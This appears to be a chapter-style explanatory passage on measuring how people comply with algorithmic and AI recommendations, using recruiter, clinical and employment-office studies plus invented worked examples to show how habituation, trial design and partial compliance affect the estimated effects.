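Users usually comply more with better software, and the extra compliance can cancel out the software's advantage. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that included test results, so the right answers were available. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew its accuracy and practised with it before the 32 decisions that counted.

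Recruiters followed the 85% accurate AI more often than the 75% accurate one and spent less time on each application, but their final decisions were slightly less accurate. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. They did better than less experienced colleagues with the weaker AI, but worse with the perfect AI because they kept overriding its correct advice.

The difference between the 75% and 85% groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from confidence that better matched the recruiters' accuracy rather than from more correct decisions.

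Dell'Acqua also used assignment to the better AI as an instrument and estimated that following advice more often lowered accuracy. That estimate is hard to interpret because assignment also changed how good the advice was and how carefully recruiters read the applications, which violates the exclusion restriction. The comparison between the groups doesn't depend on this assumption and is the better evidence.

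Store managers can also comply at the wrong times. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* reports a field experiment with software that recommends when to order stock and how much. Managers delayed recommended orders, placed orders when the software recommended none, and tended to increase the quantities. They departed from the advice most when the algorithm was most precise, and complied more when it was least precise and their own judgement was most useful. This is probably because managers trust themselves when demand is steady and turn to the software when demand is hard to forecast, which is also when the software is less accurate.

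In those stores, a campaign to raise the overall compliance rate would help if managers began to accept recommendations when demand was steady, but it would do harm if they stopped correcting the software when demand was erratic.

### Correct and incorrect compliance

An override worsens the result if the recommendation was better than the user's own choice, and improves it if the recommendation was worse. Full compliance would therefore improve overall results only if, across all overridden cases, the losses from overriding add up to more than the gains.

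In the invented employment office, caseworkers follow 700 of 1,000 recommendations. Suppose that the recommended decision is right, meaning better for the jobseeker, in 750 cases:

| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 600 | 150 |
| Recommendation wrong | 100 | 150 |

Caseworkers make the right decision in 600 + 150 = 750 cases. Following every recommendation would also produce 750 right decisions, so forcing caseworkers to comply would not increase the total, although different jobseekers would benefit. Perfect use of the software would mean following the 750 right recommendations and overriding the 250 wrong ones, a compliance rate of 75%. The office is already close to that rate, even though a quarter of its decisions are wrong.

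Another office could have the same software and the same 70% compliance rate, but with caseworkers who follow right and wrong recommendations equally often. They would follow 525 right recommendations and override 75 wrong ones, making only 600 right decisions. Full compliance would add 150 right decisions. Caseworkers in the first office follow 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, while those in the second follow 70% of both.

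If every mistake is equally harmful, overrides help when more than half of them reject wrong advice. But if following wrong advice does four times as much harm as overriding right advice, an override is worthwhile whenever the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds one in five. A doctor who rejects a dose because she suspects it is dangerous may therefore be right, even if most such suspicions are mistaken.

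More accurate software makes good overrides harder. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation from Dell'Acqua's 85%-accurate AI gets 85 of 100 decisions right. A recruiter using the 75%-accurate AI has to correct at least 11 more errors than they introduce to beat that. The 85%-accurate AI makes only 15 errors in 100 decisions, so a recruiter who overrides 20 of its recommendations at random would correct about 3 errors and introduce about 17. Careful reading can still be worthwhile, but it isn't worth overriding recommendations just to show independence.

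A hospital can fill in such a table by asking expert doctors to rate the decisions afterwards, as in the Kenyan study. An employment office could instead test its overrides directly. Whenever a caseworker wanted to override the software, a computer would randomly decide whether the override stood or the recommendation took effect. If jobseekers found work more often when the override stood, the caseworkers were right on balance.

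The office could do this only where both options were acceptable, and caseworkers would need a way to exempt urgent cases. It would also have to collect overrides for a long time, because with 300 split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in employment would extend about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate.

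## How compliance changes with repeated use

Testing overrides takes months, and caseworkers may respond differently to the software by the end. They may pay less attention to its recommendations (alert fatigue), which lowers compliance, or accept them without checking (automation bias), which raises it. They may also learn which recommendations to trust, which can leave compliance unchanged. A single compliance figure for the whole trial can therefore mislead.

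Suppose the invented employment office uses its software for six months. As before, the recommendation is right in 750 of every 1,000 cases. The table shows how caseworkers behave before they have seen any recommendations, how they behave when they first see one, and three ways they might behave after six months.

| Caseworkers | Right recommendations matched | Wrong recommendations matched | Agreement | Right decisions |
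|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 525 | 75 | 60% | 70% |
| Shown for the first time | 600 | 100 | 70% | 75% |
| Six months, fatigued | 525 | 75 | 60% | 70% |
| Six months, over-reliant | 675 | 225 | 90% | 70% |
| Six months, more selective | 625 | 75 | 70% | 80% |

Fatigue lowers agreement with the AI and over-reliance raises it, but both eliminate the benefit. When users follow recommendations more selectively, the benefit doubles and agreement stays at 70%.

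An average over users can hide differences in how their compliance changes. At Penda Health, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Those at the 90th percentile, who left the most, began to leave more visits in red again towards the end of the coaching period.

### The evidence on alert fatigue

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial. The response rate fell slowly, by 2.7% in each successive period. At the end it was still between 30% and 40%, which was most of its original level.

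In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The first was that clinicians get used to an alert and stop noticing it, and the second was that they receive too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

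The number of reminders mattered more. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. These comparisons are between clinicians, so differences in their patients may explain part of the pattern. But if the pattern is causal, a hospital that keeps adding alerts will see compliance fall year after year even if nobody tires of any particular alert. Removing repeats would then raise compliance more than redesigning old alerts to look new, which would have little effect.

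Researchers rarely define alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined did, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure, but it is better than the override rate, which also rises when users learn to reject bad alerts.

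Automation bias doesn't necessarily grow with use either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate a user's first reaction to recommendations from the changes caused by repeated use. Let M(past, now) be the average outcome at a given time. "Past" is 1 if the caseworker saw recommendations in all earlier cases and 0 if in none. "Now" is 1 if the caseworker sees a recommendation in the current case and 0 if not.

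| Effect | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | M(1,1) − M(0,0) | What does constant use achieve, compared with no use? |
| Immediate (δ) | M(0,1) − M(0,0) | What happens when someone sees the advice for the first time? |
| Habituation (Δ) | M(1,1) − M(0,1) | What does earlier exposure add or take away? |
| Skilling (λ) | M(1,0) − M(0,0) | How do people decide when they lose the software, compared with people who never had it? |

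The first three are linked by τ = δ + Δ. In the office with over-reliant caseworkers, the immediate effect is 75% − 70% = +5 points of right decisions and the habituation effect is 70% − 75% = −5 points. They cancel, so the global effect in month six is zero. An ordinary trial that measured outcomes in that month would find no effect, and the office might discard software that had helped at first. If the effect had fallen steadily from 5 points to zero, a trial that averaged all six months would show an average gain of about 2.5 points, even though the gain was gone by month six.

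A positive immediate effect with negative habituation suggests refresher training, or showing recommendations only where they are most useful. The opposite pattern, early harm followed by improvement, suggests letting people practise before they use the software on real cases. The signs of the two effects alone can't distinguish fatigue from over-reliance, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Agreement rates would also help, since in the office they are 60% with fatigue and 90% with over-reliance.

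Measuring the skilling effect, λ, requires taking the software away. If the over-reliant caseworkers then made the right decision in only 66% of cases, λ would be −4 points, a sign that they had lost some of their own skill. The effect can perhaps also be positive, since the customer-support agents stayed faster when their AI assistant was down.

A benefit can shrink over time for reasons other than habituation. Between month one and month six, the global effect changes by (δ₆ − δ₁) + Δ₆, where δ₁ and δ₆ are the effects on caseworkers who first see the software in those months, and Δ₆ is the change due to repeated exposure by month six. Suppose the global effect falls from 5 points to zero, but caseworkers who first see the software in month six gain only 1 point. Then repeated exposure accounts for 1 of the 5 lost points. The other 4 have some other cause, such as a change in the jobseekers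 or caseworkers' growing experience in the job.

Habituation can also change either part of the dilution formula, the first stage or the effect among compliers. On first exposure, the software changes 10% of decisions, with an average gain of 50 points in each. If caseworkers come to over-rely on it, it changes 30% of decisions, but the average gain is zero because half of the changes are for the worse. If they learn to use it selectively, it again changes 10% of decisions, and every change is an improvement. A first stage measured in the first month therefore can't be used to correct an outcome measured in the sixth.

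### When one user handles both groups of cases

The employment office randomises by case, which works if caseworkers judge each case independently. If earlier cases affect how they judge later ones, the trial measures the effect of seeing recommendations half the time, but the office wants to know the effect of seeing them all the time.

Suppose over-reliance grows in proportion to the share of cases in which a caseworker sees the recommendation. A caseworker who sees it in half of cases then becomes half as over-reliant as one who always sees it. In those cases, agreement reaches 80% instead of 90%, and 72.5% of decisions are right. The trial would measure a benefit of 2.5 points in month six, although showing every recommendation would bring no benefit.

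Seeing the software's recommendations in earlier cases can also change how physicians handle cases where the software is hidden. *Electronic health record nested pragmatic randomized controlled trial of a reminder system* is the protocol for a trial of reminders to check lithium levels in the blood of patients with mood disorders. The trial randomises patients, so the same physicians treat both groups. According to the protocol, physicians may order more tests for the control group too, which would make the reminders look less effective than they are.

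Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three simple models of behaviour. In the formulas below, p is the share of cases in which users see the recommendation, m is the share of recommendations that are right, and s is the strength of the carryover from earlier cases. The last column uses p = 0.5, m = 0.75 and s = 0.2.

| With exposure, users | Error in a long trial | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all advice more (automation bias) | −(1 − p)(2m − 1)s | −5 points |
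| Follow advice less after each error they see (alert fatigue) | +(1 − p)(2m − 1)(1 − m)s | +1.25 points |
| Follow right advice more and wrong advice less | −(1 − p)s | −10 points |

A minus sign means that the trial understates the effect of constant use. The first row has the opposite sign from the office example because, in this model, users' own decisions match right and wrong recommendations equally often, so following more advice improves results whenever the software is right more than half the time. The office's caseworkers have some judgement, which they lose when they rely on the software too much. So even if evaluators know that users are growing more compliant, they can't tell whether the trial overstates or understates the effect without knowing how well users spot bad advice.

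### How judges receive their cases

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, make a similar argument about judges. In their model, a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it with probability J, which they call responsiveness. In one version, responsiveness grows with exposure:

J = b + a × (share of the judge's cases so far in which the recommendation appeared)

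Here b is the judge's responsiveness without exposure and a is how strongly exposure raises it. Let ρ be the gap between how often the software recommends detention and how often the judge would choose it unaided. The effect on the detention rate is J × ρ.

Suppose b = 0.2, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, and two identical judges hear equal numbers of cases. If each judge sees the recommendation in a random half of their cases, J settles at 0.4 and the measured effect is 12 percentage points. If one judge sees it in every case and the other in none, J is 0.6 for the first judge and the measured effect is 18 points. Both designs show the recommendation in half of all cases, but the first design understates the effect of full deployment by aρ/2, or 6 points.

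Raji and Liu model judges who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings and become less responsive as they see more of them. In that model, randomising by case overstates the effect, because judges who see half the warnings are less overloaded than they would be under full deployment.

Raji and Liu's argument is relevant to the trial in Dane County, where a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. An earlier analysis tested whether the scores in some cases affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu point out that the test rearranged the order of the cases but kept the share with scores the same. If the judge's responsiveness depends on that share, it barely changes once the judge has heard enough cases, so the test can't detect this dependence.

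This shows that the trial could have missed such an effect, but not that there was one. Raji and Liu based their exposure model on research about people's preference for consistency and didn't measure how real judges respond to more or less exposure. In their simulations on the Dane County data, the estimated effect for some groups changed as much as tenfold, but their models generated the responses.

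Real judges also differ in how strict they are. If a trial had only two judges and gave the software to one, it couldn't separate the software's effect from the difference in strictness, so randomising by judge needs many judges.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise users to different start and stop dates, in what they call a stepped double wedge design. With three periods, the design has six groups. The last column shows the group sizes their formula gives for 120 caseworkers.

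| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Shown | Shown | Shown | 22 |
| Never | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | 27 |
| Starts in period 2 | Hidden | Shown | Shown | 19 |
| Starts in period 3 | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | 22 |
| Stops in period 2 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden | 14 |
| Stops in period 3 | Shown | Shown | Hidden | 16 |

In period 3, the office can estimate each effect by subtracting one group's average outcome from another's:

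- **Global:** "always" minus "never".
- **Immediate:** "starts in period 3" minus "never".
- **Habituation:** "always" minus "starts in period 3".
- **Skilling:** "stops in period 3" minus "never".

The "never" group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

This design estimates the global effect less precisely than a trial that gives half the caseworkers the software throughout. Only 49 of the 120 caseworkers contribute to the estimate in period 3, whereas all 120 would in the simpler trial. To match that trial's precision, the office would need about two and a half times as many caseworkers. With T periods, this design has 2T groups, so it needs at least 2T users, and more with the recommended group sizes.

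Randomising by case is biased but more precise, so in a small trial it may still come closer to the truth about the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find how many users the staggered design needs before its typical error is smaller:

| Carryover | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Learning which advice to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.05) | 3,678 | Never in the simulations | 1,247 |
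| Medium (0.1) | 833 | Never in the simulations | 260 |
| Strong (0.2) | 175 | 5,827 | Always better |

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The median trial had 89 users who made 28 decisions each. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after users lost access to the software, although every trial had users who saw its advice more than once. An AI tool screened the papers, and a single researcher checked the results and corrected the tool's answer to this question for 36 trials. The exact count may therefore be slightly off, but a fair number of errors would not change the conclusion that most trials did not examine either question.

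An office with 120 caseworkers would probably do better with three groups: one that always has the software, one that never does, and one that starts in the final period. Comparing these groups at the end of the trial gives the global, immediate and habituation effects, but not the skilling effect. If caseworkers discuss the software with each other, researchers may have to randomise whole offices instead of individual caseworkers.

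### When learning looks like fatigue

Compliance with alerts can fall because users have learned from them. Suppose software checks 1,000 prescriptions a month from a group of doctors. At first it flags 150 simple slips and 50 difficult cases, and the doctors change the prescription for 80% of the slips and 20% of the difficult cases. By month six, the doctors have learned to avoid most of the slips.

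| | Simple slips flagged | Difficult cases flagged | Alerts followed | Compliance | Alerts not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 150 | 50 | 130 of 200 | 65% | 70 |
| Month 6 | 30 | 50 | 34 of 80 | 43% | 46 |

Compliance has dropped by 22 points, even though the doctors are as willing as before to follow each type of alert and fewer flagged problems remain. It dropped because the alerts they no longer trigger were the ones they accepted easily. Clinicians at Penda also came to trigger fewer red alerts, but the left-in-red rate avoids this problem because it covers all visits.

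Evaluators who use the measure of fatigue that Ray and colleagues propose could also mistake this learning for fatigue, unless they account for the changing mix of alerts. They can do so by calculating compliance separately for simple and difficult alerts. In this example, those rates would stay at 80% and 20%. A control group in silent mode would show whether the slips had become rarer for some other reason, such as a change in the patients.

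A manager who attributed the drop in compliance to fatigue might switch the alerts off. The slips might then return, unless the doctors had learned to avoid them for good. Withdrawing the alerts from a random half of the doctors would show whether they still need occasional reminders.

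## Reading a small or null result and applying it elsewhere

The employment office's software may still be useful even if a trial finds no clear effect on employment. Such a result has four common explanations, and each requires a different measurement.

| Explanation | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers didn't follow the advice | Agreement rates with the recommendation shown and hidden |
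| The advice was no better than usual practice | Quality of the recommended and the usual decision in cases where they differ |
| The decision hardly affects the outcome | Effect of the decision itself, from a trial that randomises it |
| The trial had too few cases | Confidence interval, compared with the smallest effect worth having |

Readers should look at the confidence interval first, because it shows whether there is a null result to explain. The office's estimate was 2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 6.4. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 5 points, which the office would be very pleased with, so the trial doesn't establish whether there was a worthwhile gain. If the interval had run from −0.5 to 0.5, the office could have ruled out any worthwhile gain, and at least one of the other three explanations would have to be true.

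A first stage near zero suggests that caseworkers didn't follow the advice, unless those in the silent group already agreed with the software in almost every case.

Suppose instead that the first stage is 30 points and employment still doesn't change. Reviewers could then compare the two options in cases where the caseworker's choice differs from the software's, without being told which is which. If they prefer each about equally often, the advice is probably no better than usual practice. If they prefer the software's choice in 80 cases out of 100, either the choice hardly affects employment or the reviewers and the software are both wrong. Only a trial that randomises the training itself could distinguish these two explanations.

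A small or null result can have several explanations at once. One is that where anyone can get an AI tool, the control group may be using one too. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, this reduced the difference in use between the treatment and control groups from 84 points to about 71. The difference was almost the same for participants with less education (70 points) and those with more (71 points), so it can't explain why one education group gained more than the other.

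### The randomised trial of AI Consult

The earlier study at Penda Health found fewer errors in clinicians' records but no clear benefit in patients' own reports. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested how an almost identical version of the tool, AI Consult, affected patients' health. Their trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

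The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family doctors decided which events counted. Neither the research assistants nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

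Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, which gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, so adjustment reversed the direction of the estimate.

#### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

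The two figures can point in opposite directions if the clinics had different failure rates and the tool's patients came disproportionately from the worse ones. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With AI | Failures | Without AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) |
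| Both | 4,000 | 98 (2.5%) | 4,000 | 70 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, but the combined results make it look harmful because most of the patients it was used for were at the clinic with sicker people.

The real trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of those in the control group, while Pipeline supplied 1.9% and 13%. Kawangware had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The trial randomized clinicians rather than patients, and with about six clinicians per clinic, chance could easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group.

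The adjusted analysis allows each clinic and each clinician to have a different underlying failure rate. This also stops a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the result. The adjusted estimate of 0.77 is therefore the better one, but it deserves less confidence than an estimate that agreed with the raw figures. The trial had only 196 failures, and the direction of the effect depends on the statistical model.

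Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This adds little evidence, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates aren't independent. The estimated absolute effect is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

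#### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given a red alert. It considered 91.8% of the tool's replies definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

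That last figure is surprisingly high, since clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. Even if all of those rejections were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified decisions must have been cases where the clinician followed at least some of the advice. The panel seems to have often considered partial compliance inadequate. Counting full and partial compliance together would have given a reassuring compliance rate of 76.8%.

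None of these figures is a first stage, because the published results don't show how often the control clinicians, who worked with the tool switched off, made the same changes unprompted. In the earlier study, clinicians who couldn't see the red alerts still resolved about 15% of them, so the tool's influence was probably somewhat smaller than the compliance figures suggest.

The evidence on whether care changed is mixed. In a review of 2,000 visits, the panel was more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear differences in the correct use of antibiotics, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in starting treatment for it. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, such as the antibiotic figures, which cover only 315 people with a fever. Still, the tool may have improved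 clinicians' notes more than their treatment.

#### The per-protocol analysis

The trial's per-protocol analysis gave the same odds ratio of 0.77, but it does not show whether unheeded advice made a difference, because it kept all 4,693 patients in the AI group, including those whose clinicians had ignored every alert. It dropped only 33 patients, all from the control group.

The 33 patients removed were probably those whose clinicians had the tool by mistake. A faulty setting in the record system briefly gave some control clinicians access, which affected 45 visits. Removing such visits corrects for control patients who received the treatment, but not for patients in the AI group whose clinicians disregarded the advice. Removing only 33 of 9,347 patients could hardly have changed the result.

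#### Would full compliance have changed the result?

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians' varying engagement with the tool may have weakened its effect. The dilution formula for alerts gives a rough idea of how much, though it needs three assumptions that the trial can't confirm:

- A red alert appears in 40% of visits, which is within the range in the earlier study.
- Patients in those visits have a 3% risk of treatment failure, compared with 1.3% for everyone else, which gives the observed 2% overall.
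- Changing the decision as the alert recommends halves that risk, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points.

If 40% of alerts change the decision, the tool lowers the failure rate by 0.40 × 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.24 percentage points, or 2.4 failures per 1,000 patients. The 40% would include all the fully followed alerts and about a third of the partly followed ones. The last column shows how many patients a trial would need, using the same allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for similarities between patients of the same clinician.

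| Alerts that change the decision | Failures prevented per 1,000 | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 311,000 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 75,000 |
| 77% | 4.6 | 19,000 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 11,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. On these assumptions, it would probably have missed the effect even if clinicians had followed every alert. Full compliance would prevent 10 failures per 1,000 only if each changed decision cut the patient's risk from 3% to 0.5%.

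Low compliance probably shrank the effect, but it doesn't explain the null result by itself. Treatment failure was rare, and most patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did, which left little room for improvement. The calculation leaves out yellow alerts and anything clinicians learned from the tool, so the true benefit could be larger.

Agweyu and colleagues also attribute the lack of precision to an unexpectedly low number of failures, but the failure rate in the control group was 2%, as they had planned for. They were optimistic in assuming that the tool would halve that rate.

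### Changed prescriptions without better care in Nigeria

Low compliance is an even weaker explanation for a disappointing result from Kano, Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers and 660 patient visits at two private clinics in early 2025. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, then could revise it after a language model commented on it. A clinic doctor examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment.

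The doctor later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers used only the later visits for the main ratings, in which the order of the plans was random. They also offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study measured the quality of decisions and not their effect on health.

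Health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests ordered for 33%. They said that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The doctors' ratings hardly improved:

| Doctor's judgement of the plan | Before AI comments | Change after AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any error | 64.2% | −0.9 points |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 points |
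| Lacks a needed medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 points |
| Lacks needed care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

Only the last three changes were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first was about −4.0 to 2.2 points, which rules out a large reduction in errors. After reading the comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for urinary infection and anaemia that did. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

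#### Better advice or more compliance?

The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed only 34% of them. To find out whether following the rest would have helped, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, compare each recommendation with the doctor's plan. Of the recommendations, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the others would not have moved it clearly in either direction.

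The counts can be used to estimate the effect full compliance would have had. In the table, net movement is the number of recommendations per patient towards the doctor's plan minus the number away from it.

| Subject of recommendation | Net movement, as followed | Net movement, if all followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Laboratory tests | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Advice to the patient | +0.10 | +0.21 |
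| Symptoms and examination | +0.13 | +0.51 |
| All | +0.30 | +0.66 |

Full compliance would have roughly doubled the overall movement towards the doctor's plan, mostly through recommendations about what to ask and examine. It would have made prescriptions slightly worse than they were with selective compliance, and testing worse still. If the reduction in errors had also doubled, it would have been about 2 points from a starting level of 64%. This calculation is crude because it counts a life-saving recommendation the same as a trivial one, and a doctor's plan can be wrong. But it suggests that the content of the advice was a bigger problem than compliance.

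Health workers also didn't filter the advice well. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought them closer to the doctor's plan and 34% of those that would have taken them further away.

Poor notes by the health workers explain only a little of this. When the researchers gave the AI the doctor's description of the patient's symptoms instead, its recommendations on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the doctor's plan. The AI models used in this study and the Kenya study date from early to mid 2025, so a current model might do much better.

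#### Reviewers who never saw the patient

The Nigerian study also gives a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan panel's judgements. Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients and judged that the AI's comments reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients reported a reduction of only 3.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

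The panel in Kenya also worked from written records when it approved of the tool's advice and disapproved of clinicians' responses. Some of the decisions it considered unjustified may have made sense to a clinician with the patient in the room. But the panel's academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and a doctor dealing with today's complaint may undervalue treatment whose benefit comes years later. Abaluck and colleagues also chose these 59 cases for their extreme or changed ratings, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary patients.

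### Applying a result at another site

Suppose a second employment office wants to use the software. A short test shows that it changes 20% of decisions there, compared with 10% in the first office. The effect among compliers in the first office was 20 points. If it is the same in the second office, the ITT effect there will be 0.20 × 20 = 4 points. But it may differ, because the second office's compliers may be different kinds of people with different gains.

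In the first office, 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers were compliers, and 60 of those 100 were over 50. Suppose that following the advice raised the older compliers' chance of work by 30 percentage points and the younger compliers' chance by 5. The average effect among compliers is still 20 points. The second office's jobseekers have the same mix of ages, but its caseworkers are as willing to follow the advice for younger people as for older ones.

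| | Compliers per 1,000, first office | Compliers per 1,000, second office | Gain per complier | Extra people in work, first office | Extra people in work, second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 60 | 60 | 30 points | 18 | 18 |
| 50 or under | 40 | 140 | 5 points | 2 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 200 | | 20 | 25 |

The second office should expect 25 more people in work per 1,000, an effect of 2.5 percentage points. Its compliance is twice as high as the first office's, but the benefit is only a quarter larger because the additional compliers have little to gain. Scaling the effect in proportion to compliance would have given 4 points.

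Calculating the first stage and the gain separately by age solves the problem in this example if the gain for each age group is the same in both offices, but it might not be. Caseworkers in the first office may have followed the advice for younger people only when they had no strong opinion of their own, whereas those in the second follow it even when they have information the software lacks. The office could not record the strength of a caseworker's opinion as easily as it could record age.

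#### When the trial itself affects compliance

Dahabreh, Robertson and Hernán (2022), in *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment*, explain when researchers can apply a trial's ITT effect to a wider population. The usual method reweights the trial's results so that the participants' recorded characteristics match that population's. This requires that everyone in the population had some chance of being in the trial, given those characteristics, and that no unrecorded difference between participants and others affects the outcome. Assignment in the trial must also work the same way as a recommendation in ordinary practice. They point out that imperfect adherence can make the method fail in two ways.

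The first problem is that a trial can itself make people comply more. If researchers visited the employment office every week to check that caseworkers were reading the recommendations, the trial measured the combined effect of the software and the visits. Reweighting the result by age or education cannot separate the two. The result still applies to an office that adopts both the software and the visits, if the other conditions hold.

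The second problem arises when something unrecorded makes people more likely both to join the trial and to comply. For example, caseworkers who volunteer to test new software may be unusually fond of it. Copying the trial's procedures in another office won't solve this, because that office has different caseworkers. Dahabreh and colleagues show that in this case, the trial's outcomes and everyone's recorded characteristics aren't enough to calculate the effect in the wider population, however large the trial is.

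Both problems matter less if almost everyone complies or if the trial closely resembles ordinary practice. The AI Consult trial resembled ordinary practice fairly closely. Advice appeared automatically during normal work, and Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow it. Clinicians had to agree to take part, but the trial excluded only 570 patients, about 5% of those who consented, because their clinician hadn't joined. If the clinicians who didn't join were less willing to take advice, the effect across the same clinics would be only slightly smaller.

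Applying the result to a rural public clinic is harder. Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, so a public clinic may have more errors to correct. Being used to feedback may make Penda's staff more willing to act on an alert. A public clinic could therefore gain more from each changed decision but change fewer of them, and the trial can't show which would matter more. A health ministry would learn more from a randomised pilot in some of its own clinics than from adjusting Penda's figures.

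### What a trial should report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of which would make null results easier to interpret. It recommends that researchers record what participants actually do, using activity logs or screen recordings, and track partial as well as full compliance. It also recommends reporting the ITT effect as the main result and the effect among compliers as a check on it. This order is sensible because the ITT effect, unlike the effect among compliers, doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction.

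The guidelines suggest defining compliance as, for example, using the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks. For decision support, this would measure only use. The Nigerian health workers received the AI's comments on every plan and would count as fully compliant, although they followed only a third of the recommendations. A trial of decision support should therefore also report:

- the agreement rate in both groups, with the control group's recommendations from silent mode;
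- how many cases produced a recommendation, and how many of those the user saw in time;
- separate figures for full, partial and no compliance, with the rule for telling them apart;
- how good the recommended and usual decisions were in cases where they differed.

Researchers should also state before the trial what size of effect would matter in practice. Readers can then tell whether a null result rules out all worthwhile effects or almost none. The guidelines recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude all effects larger than the chosen size.

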